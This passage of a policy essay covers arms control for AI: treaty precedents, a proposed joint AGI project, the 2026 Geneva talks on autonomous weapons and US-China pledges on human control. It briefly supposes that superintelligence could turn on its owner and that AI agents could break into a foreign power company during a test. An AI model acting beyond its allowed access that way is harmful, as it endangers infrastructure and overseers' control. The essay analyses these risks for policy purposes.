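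- By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria, which joined in 2013, went on using chemical weapons anyway.

Armies could do without most of what these treaties banned, and cheating on the missile-defence treaty would have been easy to see. Autonomous weapons, however, are useful and hard to inspect. Hostility can also lead states to abandon a ban that once seemed secure. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia.

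Superintelligence differs from most of these weapons because it might destroy its owner. Germ weapons carry a similar risk, since a disease can spread back to the army that released it. That risk helped persuade President Nixon to give them up in 1969, before there was any treaty. But the Soviet Union was not persuaded, and used the treaty as cover for its own germ weapons programme. A shared danger therefore makes agreement easier only if both governments believe the danger is real.

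### Building it together

States could also agree to build advanced AI jointly. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). A single international body would do all of the most advanced research, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. Each state would share in the result, so it would have less reason to fear coming second.

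The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have put the world's uranium mines and most dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would go first, and the plan failed within months.

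Aschenbrenner also favours offering China a deal, but only once the United States is clearly ahead. The United States would then share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it against China. Chinese leaders would have to trust a country that could break its promise at no risk, which is the same commitment problem that can cause preventive war.

A joint project would still need inspections, because each member could use what its scientists learned to start a secret project at home. It would also give whoever ran it extraordinary power. Its main advantage is that the developers would have no competitor to beat, so they could stop when something went wrong.

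### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

Negotiators have had a much smaller task in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which banned blinding lasers in 1995. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations in October, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that 50 states proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft.

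Le Poidevin (2026) wrote in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations when the convention's review conference opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites diplomats who said that the American delegates, by contrast, looked for wording that everyone could accept.

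But the United States did not want a binding treaty either. RBC-Ukraine mentions an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. It adds that in September, American and Russian delegates removed from a draft the requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

The talks ended on 21 November with states agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. A group of experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners saw two more years of delay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The campaigners have the better case, because the states that blocked negotiations in November can block a binding text in 2028.

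Antena 3 lists China, Ukraine and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China gave up little by this, since Russia was sure to object. In 2018 China had also said it wanted to ban only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed what people expected of them, which hardly any general would want. Ukraine's position is more striking because no country depends more on drones, although its pilots still confirm most attacks.

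Accounts differ on where France and Germany stood. Bot Mutiny includes them in the group of 50 that asked for negotiations, while Antena 3 lists them as opponents of a binding law. Both accounts draw on the Guardian. The two governments may have wanted negotiations but not a binding law.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as happened with the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. More than 100 states have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and Ukraine have not. Russia has fired cluster munitions throughout the war in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. A treaty without the major military powers could still stigmatise autonomous weapons, but it would not restrain the states competing most intensely.

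### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government had announced any plan to automate that decision, and it included no way to check compliance. It also does not cover a president who launches missiles because an AI system gave a false warning.

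Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

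Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it was not an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a similar case in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in a similar way in June 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship by mistake, to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the ship.

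However, a hotline only works if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The investor Stephen Wu says the important questions about the new channel are what counts as an "incident" and who will be at each end.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also described the agreement more broadly, as covering any military decision that AI makes. Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and then leave thousands of individual attacks to software. The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer who presses "accept" every few seconds would count.

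Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Chinese state media describe Xi's position more generally. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. In Geneva that week, American delegates mentioned the presidents' talks about human control but would not accept a binding treaty. In his summit speech, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

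Trump and Xi also joined Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen to declare that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody should fight one. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. Gorbachev also accepted intrusive inspections, which Soviet leaders had refused for decades, whereas the three leaders in Shenzhen set no date for talks and promised no cuts. Hilotin (2026) reports in *No winners in nuclear war* that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February without a successor.

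Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He suggests that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, a surprisingly good Chinese model could end the talks by undermining that confidence. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
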